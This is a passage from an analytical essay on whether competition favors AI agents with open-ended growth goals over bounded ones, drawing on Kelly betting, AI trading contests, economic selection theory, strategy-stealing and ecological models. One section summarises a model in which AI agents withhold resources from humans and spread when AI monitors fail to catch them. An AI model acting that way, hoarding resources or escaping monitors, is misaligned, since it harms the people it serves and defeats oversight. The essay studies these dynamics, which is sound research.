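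So far each agent has borne its own losses. Now suppose that a lineage divides its money equally among its copies before each round, lets each copy stake half its share on a separate 60% bet, and then combines the proceeds. With two copies, both win 36% of the time, one wins and one loses 48% of the time, and both lose 16% of the time. The growth rate is:

0.36 ln(1.5) + 0.48 ln(1) + 0.16 ln(0.5) = 0.035

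A 50% stake shrinks a lone bettor's typical wealth by 3.3% a bet, but with one partner, typical wealth grows by 3.6%. With ten copies it grows by 8.9%, close to the 10% growth of the mean. If ten copies staked everything they have, they would lose it all in about one round in 9,500.

Pooling removes most of the penalty for aggression without anyone becoming more cautious. It also favors large lineages, because they can place more separate bets. But the copies have to share their winnings, and ten million copies of a customer-service agent working for different companies don't do that unless the companies agree. Small bounded agents can also pool their risks, for example by buying insurance.

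The calculation assumes that the bets are independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of r, any number of copies spreads risk no better than 1/r independent bets. At a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are no safer than five independent bettors. Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and using several models may not solve the problem. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1, a startup that has AI models trade in financial markets, describes one shared error. An early version of its instructions listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, despite an explicit note about the order, and so misjudged the market.

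Rare shared errors are enough to ruin a lineage that stakes everything each round. Suppose a flaw in the model they share makes all the lineage's copies lose at once in one round out of 250. The lineage then has an even chance of ruin within 173 rounds, no matter how many copies it has. If it staked only half its wealth, it would lose that half in each of these rounds and could recover.

Bad conditions that last have a similar effect. Eden and colleagues show that when good and bad periods persist, a given span of time contains fewer effectively independent draws, so unusually bad stretches are more common than a simple coin model implies. A thousand trades made during a single boom provide little evidence of how a lineage would fare in a slump.

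Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by people, shows how quickly bets can fail together. It bet that shares in companies supplying computing power, electricity and data storage would rise and that shares in some software companies would fall. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI炒股神童，持仓缩水92%* (2026), the fund used leverage of up to 400% and gained 439% in the first half of 2026. In July both bets failed at once, its brokers demanded more collateral, and it lost 67% in a month. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, puts the loss for the whole quarter at 65%. By 凤凰网's figures, an investor who joined in January would still have been up about 78% at the end of July, while one who joined at the end of June would have had a third of their money left.

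Biologists call the cautious response to shared risks bet-hedging. Many desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant each year. Suppose that half of all years are wet, and that a seed that sprouts leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a drought. If every seed sprouts, the average number of seeds grows 2.5-fold a year, but the first drought wipes out the lineage. Under the Kelly calculation, typical growth is highest when 37.5% of seeds sprout, at 25% a year.

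Holding seeds back makes sense because a drought hits the whole desert at once. If each seed instead faced a separate risk of being eaten, the losses would average out across thousands of seeds, and the lineage would do better to let them all sprout. Selection among AI agents should likewise favor caution about risks all copies share, such as a flaw in the model or a market crash, and much less caution about risks each copy faces alone.

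### A contest with real money

Nof1's trading contest, Alpha Arena, gave six language models $10,000 each in October 2025 and told them to make as much profit as possible. The models traded cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention and could take positions worth up to 20 times the money they put down. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had gained 22%, DeepSeek had gained 5%, and the other four had lost between 31% and 63%, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪网. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives somewhat different closing balances for the losers, but matches on the top two and also shows heavy losses for the rest.

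Nof1 published details of one model's trading account. On 20 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 23% and held positions worth about $91,000 on an account of about $12,300. Orders to sell automatically if prices fell were meant to limit the loss to about $1,950, or 16% of the account. But all three positions were bets on cryptocurrencies rising, so they were likely to lose money together. Around 22 October the market turned, most of the models went from profit to loss, and Claude ended with a loss.

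Taking large risks didn't always end badly. Qwen consistently took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, and it won. Nof1 noted that the models' confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded, which suggests that Qwen won at least partly by luck.

The second season gave eight models $10,000 each in each of four contests, one of which encouraged high leverage. The models traded assets linked to American technology stocks for two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that together they lost about a third of their money and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Qwen, which had made only 43 trades in the whole first season, made 1,418 in a single contest, in which the best performer, Grok 4.20, made 158.

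Other contests have had similar results. ThinkAdvisor cites a blogger's survey of 11 contests in which at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten newer models each started with $100,000 and traded mainly currencies for six weeks. Their results ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss. Two models that used relatively high leverage had larger falls along the way, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished near its starting balance.

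These contests are weak evidence on whether aggressive growth survives bad luck, because most of the models showed no sign of an edge. Without an edge, the Kelly stake is zero and any larger stake loses money in the long run, so the size of the stake affects only how fast the money is lost. The contests were also too short to identify which models do have an edge. If six traders with no skill each made 43 even-money trades, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them won 26 or more, about as many as a trader who wins 60% of the time would average.

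## Do markets reward firms and investors that pursue growth above all?

A trading contest that lasts a few weeks can't show which traits win out over decades. Economists have argued about that since 1950. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition leaves only firms and investors that act as if they maximized profit or held accurate beliefs. If that is true, and if maximizing profit means growing without limit, then markets already select for expansionists and would presumably do the same with AI agents. Formal work only partly supports the hypothesis, and it mostly contradicts the idea that maximizing profit means unlimited growth, because in the standard model a profit-maximizing firm stops growing at a certain size.

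### Alchian's version and Friedman's

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever reasoning led to those results. This doesn't require managers to choose the most profitable action, which they can't simply do when the future is uncertain, because every action has a range of possible results. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are the ones on that road, though they knew no more than the rest.

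In this version, survivors only have to do better than their actual competitors, and luck may be enough. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many companies started. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

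In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a business whose behavior happens to be consistent with maximizing returns will prosper and gain resources to expand, while other businesses will lose resources unless outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that this is a stronger claim than Alchian's, since a market can't select a profit maximizer if no firm is one. Stephen Enke had tried to address this problem in 1951 by arguing that in a fiercely competitive industry, only firms close to the optimum would earn enough to survive.

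Markets could select among firms in two ways. Profitable firms can reinvest their earnings and outgrow the others, or investors can refuse money to firms that perform badly. Selection through reinvestment is not fully reliable, because prices change as capital moves between firms, and the firm that was most profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones for this reason.

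### Why a profit-maximizing firm eventually fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested Friedman's claim in a model with uncertain earnings and bankruptcy. It works as follows:

1. A firm starts with some capital. Its earnings vary randomly around a positive average, and it fails the first time its capital reaches zero.
2. The owner decides when to withdraw money. Profit means the expected total of all withdrawals, with later ones counting for less.
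3. Each extra dollar left in the firm makes failure less likely, but this benefit shrinks as the reserve grows. Above a certain level, a dollar is worth more to the owner outside the firm, so the owner withdraws everything above that level.
4. The firm's capital therefore never exceeds a fixed cap. A long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and given unlimited time such a run is certain to come.

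An owner who withdraws less than the firm earns on average has no such cap. The firm's capital tends to grow, and the firm has some chance of never failing.

To see what this choice costs, suppose a firm earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and its owner discounts the future at 5% a year. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, the profit-maximizing cap is about $84 million. The table compares three policies for a firm that starts with that amount.

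| Policy | Chance of surviving forever | Present value of expected withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw everything above $84 million | 0% | $200 million |
| Withdraw $8 million a year | 57% | $134 million |
| Withdraw $5 million a year | 88% | $94 million |

However, a firm that is certain to fail can still last a long time. The profit-maximizing firm lasts 121 years on average. If its owner doubled the cap to $168 million, it would last about 8,700 years. A bounded agent that stops accumulating at a generous reserve is also certain to fail in this model, but too far in the future to matter to almost anyone. This result depends on losses being independent from one period to the next, and a long slump could end either firm much sooner.

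Dutta and Radner argue that a firm can hold back money from its investors and still get financing, because some firms are more productive than others. A firm that could earn more than the market return can offer investors that return and still keep some money in reserve. The argument fails only if investors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since they would then put all their money into profit-maximizing copies. AI software can be copied very quickly, but data centers and customer relationships can't, so this exception probably doesn't cover AI companies.

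If new firms enter every year, the number of profit maximizers levels off because old ones keep failing. Firms that never fail accumulate, so the profit maximizers' share of all firms falls toward zero. But the argument about AI agents is about resources, not the number of firms. Dutta and Radner mention a related model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which firms that put survival first eventually make up most firms, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

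The model also leaves out what happens to the money after the owner withdraws it. An owner who puts every withdrawal into new firms could keep getting richer even though each firm eventually fails.

### Hoarding in the laboratory

Dutta and Radner's result requires some owners to hold back more cash than is profitable, which people readily do. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014), the economist Ryan Oprea gave each subject a cash account that rose or fell five times a second, rising slightly more often. The subject set a ceiling, and the software paid out any cash above it. If the account hit zero, the subject was bankrupt for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random moment, and the subject lost any cash still in the account.

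Subjects moved toward the most profitable ceiling when it also gave good odds of survival. When profit and survival conflicted, they persistently set their ceilings too high. Changes to the feedback, the parameters and the framing didn't correct this.

Ordinary caution can't explain this. *Supplement to “Survival Versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”* (Oprea, 2014) shows that the typical subject could have earned more on average, with less variation, by lowering the ceiling. Only the cash in the account was at risk, so an extremely cautious subject would have withdrawn everything at once and gone bankrupt on purpose. The subjects seem to have valued keeping the firm alive for its own sake, which is a reason to accumulate cash but not a desire for unlimited wealth.

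### Selection by patience and accurate beliefs

Different traits matter most for investors. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. They proved that an investor's long-run survival in these markets depends entirely on patience and accurate beliefs. An investor survives if their consumption does not shrink toward zero.

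Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two traits in a survival index for the case where each period's outcome is an independent draw:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

The discount factor is the weight an investor gives to the next period relative to this one. The belief error measures how far the investor's probabilities are from the true ones. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

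Suppose two investors have accurate beliefs and value consumption in proportion to its logarithm. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, they reinvest 99% and 95% of their wealth each period. They earn the same return because they agree about the odds, so the ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the other's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, each period. If the patient investor starts with 1% of the total wealth, the two have equal wealth after ln(99)/ln(0.99/0.95), or about 111 periods. This is the share equation with a growth gap of about 4.1 percentage points per period.

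Patience can make up for some bad judgment. Suppose that each period one of two outcomes occurs, and that the first has a true probability of 60%. If the patient investor believes it is 70%, the belief error is:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

This error is smaller than the 0.041 advantage from patience, so the patient investor still wins, though it now takes about 246 periods to draw level. If it believes the probability is 75%, the error rises to 0.054 and the patient investor vanishes.

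The index does not depend on an investor's attitude to risk. All investors face the same prices, so the ratio of the values any two of them place on an extra unit of consumption changes only with their discount factors and beliefs. If one investor's value grows without limit relative to the other's while the economy's total consumption stays bounded, that investor's consumption must approach zero, whatever their attitude to risk.

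This is compatible with the earlier finding that bettors who stake the Kelly amount outgrow bolder and more timid ones, because those bettors reinvested everything at fixed odds and their total wealth had no upper limit. When Blume and Easley let the economy grow, the shape of the utility function matters again. Consider a patient investor, with a discount factor of 0.99, whose utility is −1/consumption. As this investor gets richer, the value of additional consumption falls quickly, so it is less willing to postpone spending. If the economy grows faster than about 4.1% a period, it loses to the logarithmic investor with a discount factor of 0.95. This is the nearest the theory comes to showing that markets penalize goals with a ceiling, and the penalty arises because the investor saves less.

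### Why incomplete markets can break the result

An investor with accurate beliefs profits from other people's mistakes by betting against them, but can't place that bet if nobody sells the right kind of financial claim.

Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example with a single asset. One trader correctly believes that money put into it will double. Another wrongly believes it will triple and therefore saves more each period. Both earn the same return, so the optimist gets richer, and the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2% within ten periods. If the two could trade a claim that paid out only when the asset tripled, the optimist would keep buying it and lose money.

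Real markets are incomplete, so overconfident AI agents might thrive in them if overconfidence led them to reinvest more. Overconfidence could also lead them to reinvest less, since a mistaken belief about returns can make an agent spend more. Blume and Easley cite work by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out, and beliefs don't determine who is driven out.

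Even in complete markets, the loser need not vanish. Borovicka analyzed two agents with different beliefs about growth and more flexible preferences than those in Blume and Easley's model. An agent survives if, whenever its share of wealth becomes small, prices move in a way that encourages it to accumulate wealth faster than the economy as a whole.

### Where agents that want only so much fit in

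Blume and Easley assume that every investor's utility always rises with consumption. Even the investor with utility −1/consumption meets this condition, but an agent whose goal can be fully met does not. The theorems therefore compare patient and impatient agents that all have open-ended goals, so they can't show that open-ended goals beat bounded ones.

A fully satisfiable agent could do rather well in a complete market. Suppose it needs one unit of consumption each period and starts out rich enough to buy a claim to one unit in every future period. It would then have what it wants forever, even if its rivals were more patient. This assumes that the seller keeps honoring the claim, even after becoming vastly richer than the agent.

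Dutta and Radner's model also doesn't require owners to want ever more. Dutta and Radner say little about what the surviving entrepreneurs want, and one of their examples is an entrepreneur who cares only about keeping the firm alive.

### What happens to real firms

More productive businesses tend to displace less productive ones, but much of the evidence measures productivity by revenue. By that measure, a plant can look productive because it is efficient or because its customers will pay more. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the two and found that plants that make more goods from the same inputs tend to charge lower prices, while plants that earn more revenue from the same inputs tend to charge higher ones. Earlier studies had therefore mixed two opposing effects and understated how much efficiency and demand each contribute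 to survival. The paper also raises the possibility that the businesses that close are less profitable but not less productive.

This fits Alchian's version well enough, since firms survive by making money however they can. But it isn't evidence that selection favors firms that want to grow, because neither efficiency nor demand measures how much a firm wants to grow.

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers often expand a company beyond the point where it benefits shareholders, because running a larger company brings them more power and often higher pay. He thought that debt and the threat of takeover would force managers to pay out what he called "free cash flow", the cash left over once a firm has funded every project worth funding. The firms he wanted to discipline look very much like the survivors in Dutta and Radner's model. Dutta and Radner concede that takeovers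 might limit hoarding if they were cheap enough.

Stock returns give Jensen some support. In *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2015) found that over the previous 40 years, American companies whose total assets had grown slowly returned 20% a year more to shareholders than those whose assets had grown fast. The difference persisted for up to five years. Their earlier figures, for 1968 to 2003, show a similar gap when every company counts equally, but a gap of only 8.4% a year when larger companies count for more, so small companies account for much of the gap.

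Other measures of growth give smaller effects. *Investment, financing activities and the predictability of stock returns* reports a finding by Titman, Wei and Xie that the fifth of firms with the largest increases in investment spending earned 0.127% a month less than expected over the following year, or about 1.5% in total. The choice of measure also matters in models of stock returns. Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2018) found in *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models* that two widely used models perform much worse if researchers replace growth in total assets with traditional measures of investment.

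Low shareholder returns after rapid growth do not show that markets stop companies from growing too fast, because the company already has the assets by the time shareholders do badly. If shareholders paid too much for its stock, they in effect financed its expansion on generous terms. Another reading is that some companies grow fast because investors consider them safe and accept lower returns, in which case the low returns are not a penalty for growth.

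If the low returns do reflect mistakes, selection should act on the investors. An investor who earned even 8% a year less than a rival, and saved at the same rate, would have about two-thirds of the rival's wealth after five years. Money would move toward investors who avoid companies that overexpand, and those companies would find it harder to raise more. But the effect lasted for decades in Cooper and colleagues' data, so this correction is slow. It would also have little effect on an AI company that could finance its growth from its own earnings.

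### What is selected

In both bodies of theory, it helps to keep resources invested, and investors also need sound judgment about where to put them. Neither reinvestment nor good judgment requires an open-ended goal. A foundation that wants to fund one hospital forever has a bounded goal but good reason to save heavily and invest carefully until its reserve is safe. Until then, it will outgrow the agent mentioned earlier that wants unlimited art and spends its wealth on it.

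An equally patient and well-informed agent that wants to fund as many hospitals as possible would outgrow the foundation only once the foundation had enough money. That could take a very long time if agents with bounded goals want large reserves. Premise 2 is plausible for patient agents with open-ended goals, but the economics gives little reason to believe it for open-ended goals in general.

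## Can agents with bounded goals keep up by copying what expansionists do?

An agent that wants unlimited art doesn't have to lose to a rival that reinvests. It could reinvest everything too, for a century if necessary, and buy the art afterward. During that century it would behave just like the rival, so competition wouldn't favor either one. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that an agent can gain influence as well as any rival by copying the rival's strategy, whatever their final goals are.

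If the assumption is true, agents can gather resources first and spend them on their own goals later, so competition need not favor any particular goal. But the assumption is only about what agents can do, and an agent whose goal is already met also needs a reason to gather more resources.

### Why copying should work

The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra move never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

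A similar symmetry applies to resources. Suppose an expansionist AI holds 1% of the world's resources and everyone else holds the other 99%. If everyone else splits into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group does what the AI does, the AI has no more reason than any other group to expect its share to grow. The groups only have to keep their gains in a flexible form, such as money or computing power, so they can decide later how to use them.

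The symmetry is exact only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. A game from a LessWrong discussion shows what can happen otherwise. Two parties compete, and at most one can win. The cautious party values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. The reckless party values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each may gamble in turn, starting with the cautious party. A gamble gives the party that takes it a 60% chance of victory, with a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles, each has a 50% chance of winning.

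The reckless party will gamble if it gets the chance, because 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3. For the cautious party, waiting is therefore worth 1.2, gambling first is worth 1.8, and surrendering at the start is worth 2, so it surrenders. It could copy the gamble, but it has too much to lose. An agent whose bounded goal is nearly met is in much the same position.

### Whether a bounded agent would bother

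The trading agent that stops at $2 million could have kept compounding its money as its rival did. It stopped because a third million would not help it achieve its goal, even if it could spend the money later. Strategy-stealing therefore lets patient agents with open-ended goals compete on equal terms, whether they want hospitals or paperclips, but it gives an agent that already has enough no reason to keep accumulating.

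Some agents whose goals appear bounded may still have a motive to expand. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with many goals would have such a motive if it couldn't fully satisfy just one of them. It might also never be certain that it has succeeded, and so use ever more resources to raise its confidence. Or it might have something it wants to defend until the end of time.

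The first two possibilities matter only if the agent acts on tiny gains, which the effort and risk of expanding could easily outweigh. Defense is a stronger motive because the agent could lose everything it cares about.

### What it costs to defend a fixed stock

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent needs $10 million of hardware and nothing more. A rival starts with $100 million and grows 10% a year. Defense has the advantage, in that the rival must spend $5 to overcome each $1 of protection. How much protection the agent needs depends on why the rival would attack:

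- **The rival attacks only for profit.** The hardware is worth $10 million to it, so $2 million of protection makes an attack pointless, and this stays true however large the rival becomes.
- **The hardware is worth more to a larger rival.** It might sit at a network junction that would make the rival's whole business 0.1% more valuable. Once the rival has more than $10 billion, the protection has to grow along with it.
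- **The rival always spends 1% of its wealth on attacks, profitable or not.** The agent then needs protection worth 0.2% of the rival's wealth from the start.

| Reason for attack | Rival has $100 million | Rival has $10 billion | Rival has $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the hardware itself | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Hardware worth more to a larger rival | $2 million | $2 million | $200 million |
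| Fixed share of wealth spent on attacks | $0.2 million | $20 million | $2 billion |

In the third case, protection costs as much as the hardware after about 41 years. From then on, an agent whose goal requires no growth has to increase its defenses by 10% a year. This defensive accumulation may look just like expansion from the outside.

An agent that starts late may be unable to keep up. Firewalls and guards earn nothing, so money spent on them stops compounding. The rival has 1% of its wealth tied up in attack. An agent a fifth of the rival's size would have the same share tied up in defense, and could match the rival's growth by reinvesting everything else at the same return. A smaller agent would have a larger share tied up and would fall further behind each year. To keep up, the hospital's agent would need to start with about $20 million, twice what its goal requires.

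Shared weaknesses can raise the cost of protection even when the rival wants only profit. If a thousand hospitals run the same software, a rival with one successful attack method could take $10 billion of hardware, and deterring it would require $2 billion of protection. But a repair to the software protects every hospital, so they could split the cost and pay $2 million each, as before. If the software has a limited number of flaws, the hospitals might find and fix them all, and then the rival's size would hardly matter.

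### Races that all sides would like to stop

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that he thinks people often conflate. In the first, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. For example, two countries that fear each other build arsenals, although both would prefer smaller ones and spend the savings on something else. In the second, some agents have a lasting advantage because of what they value. Coordination can in principle solve the first problem, since everyone gains from a truce that holds, but it helps much less with the second.

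A simple model of the first problem has two agents that each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each decides how much of its half to burn on getting there, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If an agent burns c and its rival burns k, it ends up with:

(0.5 − c) + c/(c + k)

When each agent plays its best reply to the other, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split it evenly anyway, each would have finished with a whole galaxy's worth, so the race wasted a quarter of the total. Neither goal gained on the other, so the strategy-stealing assumption holds throughout.

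In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled a much longer race of this kind. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" toward further oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive keeps them. Colonists at the front have to travel at the highest speed they can sustain, because any lineage that could go faster without dying out would already have overtaken them.

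This makes life at the front extremely wasteful. On average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another. If it takes a trillion ordinary seeds to get one through, a million seeds that are twice as hardy would do as well, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on each. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model predicts that colonists would use up the resources that support fast growth and leave large amounts of everything else unused.

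A truce would help the first colonists, who presumably want something besides speed. But Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and over many generations the front fills with colonists who mainly value whatever keeps them there. The leaders can then reach a point where they no longer want a truce. Their descendants keep these preferences even after falling behind, and hurry to catch up instead of building something lasting. Hanson (2008) later argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

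*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. There would be few generations if seeds could cross very long distances directly. A variant that gains 1% on its rivals each generation is about 3% ahead after three generations and about 21,000 times ahead after a thousand. Hanson suggests that his analysis might extend to companies "colonizing" new concepts and designs. Among AI agents, prompts could go through far more generations than models, because people may train a new model once or twice a year but copy and edit a prompt every day.

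### Rivals that value growth itself

The second problem arises if a rival wants the new galaxy only as a means of reaching the next one. These are the "locust-like" values mentioned earlier, a label that Carlsmith came to regret. Such a rival might burn a whole galaxy to arrive at the next one 1% sooner. Even an agent that wants only paperclips would consider that a waste, because it could have made the galaxy into paperclips.

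In the two-galaxy model, this rival burns its entire half of the old galaxy. The other agent's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the new one and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. The rival gets the other 71% of the new galaxy. If the agent copied the rival and burned its whole half, it would win half of the new galaxy but have nothing left of the old one, for a total of 0.5. The agent could therefore match the rival by copying it, but would be worse off by its own standard, so it burns less and the rival ends up with more.

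Carlsmith argues that no truce is possible with such a rival, because it wants the waste itself. Whether that is true depends on exactly what the rival values. If it cared only about how much new territory it held, the other agent could offer it three-quarters of the new galaxy in return for burning nothing. Both would be better off than if they raced, although the rival would still get most of the galaxy. No such deal is possible with a rival that values consuming resources, or that would put everything it saved into the next race.

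Perhaps nobody will ever build an agent with exactly these values. Carlsmith acknowledges that he could pick whichever competitor makes the assumption fail, and that it would be remarkable if the assumption held against every possible competitor. But he also expects competition to push somewhat in this direction, by favoring agents that have come to value money or power for its own sake. He proposes restricting this kind of competition, which he considers dangerous in itself.

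### Other things an agent cannot copy

Carlsmith's other examples don't require such unusual rivals. An agent might fail to keep up because:

- it refuses to lie, cheat or steal, and its rival doesn't;
- the most competitive strategy involves suffering or tyranny, which the agent wants to prevent;
- it has vulnerable people to protect;
- other people find its rival's values easier to adopt;
- it stops to reflect, while its rival makes mistakes faster and gains from some of them.

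An agent that works for people and acts only on plans its principal understands and approves can't use a strategy that is too complex to explain. It also loses time whenever it waits for an answer. The principal may make poor choices too, such as handing resources to a badly designed AI.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) formally models the case where agents have people to protect. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Some leave a share of their resources to humans, and others leave nothing. Those that leave nothing spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give up. The penalty can come from monitors, developers who retire a variant, or customers who stop using it.

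Suppose generous agents leave people 10% and ungenerous agents leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the ungenerous agents and confiscate 15% of what they have, the expected penalty is 7.5%, and ungenerous agents spread. If monitors catch 80%, the penalty is 12%, and ungenerous agents die out. But the monitors may themselves be AI agents from the same population, in which case detection gets worse as ungenerous agents spread. With the same numbers, ungenerous agents then take over if they make up more than about 17% of the population, and disappear if they make up less.

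How well an agent can copy an expansionist depends on how long it can put off its goal. An agent that wants to make art can keep everything for now and make the art later. A defender of strategy-stealing would advise generous agents to delay in the same way, but people need food, land and energy in the meantime. Even agents that care about people may leave the giving to one another, since a gift from any one of them serves the goals of the others too. Mohseni finds that because of this, a single well-meaning AI isn't enough to keep people as well off as they were before AI.

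### The cost of trusting one's successors

"Gather now, spend later" also assumes that whoever does the spending will still have the original goal. One argument that competition will keep shaping values is based on the effort needed to ensure this. It starts from the claim that agents that value hard work should outcompete agents that value leisure. The strategy-stealing reply is that a sophisticated agent that values leisure will work hard now and relax later. The rejoinder is that this agent must work to ensure that its future self and its successors still value leisure, while an agent that is content for any successor to hold power doesn't need to make that effort.

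Suppose each new model makes a lineage 50% more productive. A careless lineage replaces its model every 12 months, and a careful one takes 15 months because it tests each successor's goals. After ten years the careless lineage has had ten replacements and is 58 times as productive as at the start. The careful one has had eight and is 26 times as productive, so the careless lineage has more than doubled its size relative to the careful one.

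Now suppose that each untested replacement has a 10% chance of losing the original goal. After ten replacements, the careless lineage has only a 35% chance of still having that goal, so its expected productivity in service of the goal is about 20 times the starting level, compared with 26 times for the careful lineage. The careful lineage therefore serves its goal better by not copying its rival, but it still ends up with less than half of the rival's resources.

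The same reasoning counts against the rigid maximizers that worry many AI safety researchers. An AI that wants only paperclips has to verify every successor thoroughly, since a slight change could mean no more paperclips. It might lose to agents that tolerate some drift. A proponent of this view, who gives continued competition over values at least a 30% chance, considers a future run by agents that tolerate drift far worse than one that humans control but better than one full of paperclips. Such competition would also be a problem for any plan to build an AI that expands for thousands of generations and then hands everything back to people, because that plan requires a goal that never drifts.

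However, selection can favor carelessness only to a point. Premise 3 requires successors to inherit the trait, and a lineage that doesn't check what its successors value also doesn't check whether they remain careless. Lineages that produce more faithful successors will, almost by definition, have more descendants like themselves. Selection will therefore probably favor an intermediate degree of fidelity, which might be lower where new resources or new kinds of AI design reward haste, and higher where few resources are left to claim.

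Checking whether goals have changed could also become easier. Computers can compare redundant copies of a goal and correct errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than mutations in animals. This helps more when an agent copies itself exactly than when a lineage trains a new model, because current models don't store their goals in a separate component that a developer could carry over unchanged.

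### How large the differences are

Many of these disadvantages may be slight. An instruction to expand now and help people later adds a few lines to an agent's prompt and almost nothing to its running costs. Other differences could favor either side. A rival with bad values may also have taboos, dependents to protect and doubts about successors. An agent that never lies may find partners more easily, and one that stops to reflect may avoid a ruinous bet.

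The share equation shows how much the size of a disadvantage matters. If expansionists grow 10% a year and agents that copy them lose 1% of that growth to their scruples, the growth rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, and expansionists would need about 4,600 years to go from 1% of resources to half. If the economy doubled every month, they would need about 55 years against agents with the same 1% handicap, and less than seven months against agents that had stopped growing.

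## Can bounded and expansionist agents coexist for good?

In the share equation, any fixed gap in growth rates shrinks the bounded agents' share toward zero, because expansionists' growth doesn't slow as they become more common. Ecologists usually assume that a species' growth slows as it spreads, because it uses up its own food and space. Under that assumption, a slow-growing type can survive indefinitely beside a faster one, though perhaps only as a minority.

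### When one competitor eliminates another

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource can't both persist under constant conditions. Even a slight advantage is enough for one to displace the other eventually. If their needs differ, both may survive, and the Lotka–Volterra competition equations specify how different the needs have to be. For expansionist and bounded agents, the equations are:

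growth of E = rE(1 − (E + aB)/K)

growth of B = sB(1 − (B + bE)/L)

- **E and B** are the numbers of expansionist and bounded agents.
- **r and s** are the rates at which expansionist and bounded agents multiply when there is plenty of room.
- **K and L** are their capacities, the numbers at which expansionist and bounded agents would stop multiplying if the other type were absent.
- **a** is the number of expansionist places that each bounded agent takes up.
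- **b** is the number of bounded places that each expansionist takes up.

Suppose there is room for 200 expansionists or 100 bounded agents, each bounded agent takes up 0.5 of an expansionist's place, and each expansionist takes up 0.3 of a bounded agent's place. Growth stops when E + 0.5B = 200 and B + 0.3E = 100, which gives about 176 expansionists and 47 bounded agents. If each expansionist instead takes up 0.6 of a bounded agent's place, the bounded agents vanish, because 200 expansionists take up 120 of their places and there are only 100.

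Bounded and expansionist agents can coexist stably only if each type limits itself more than it limits the other. Each additional expansionist uses up 1/200, or 0.5%, of the room for expansionists. If it also uses up 0.3% of the room for bounded agents, expansionists run out of room first, but if it uses up 0.6%, bounded agents do. In symbols, coexistence requires b < L/K and a < K/L. If both conditions fail, each type can keep the other out, and the winner depends on the starting numbers.

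Neither condition includes the growth rates r and s. Expansionists that could double every month would fill their places much sooner than those that could double only every decade, but 47 bounded agents would remain either way.

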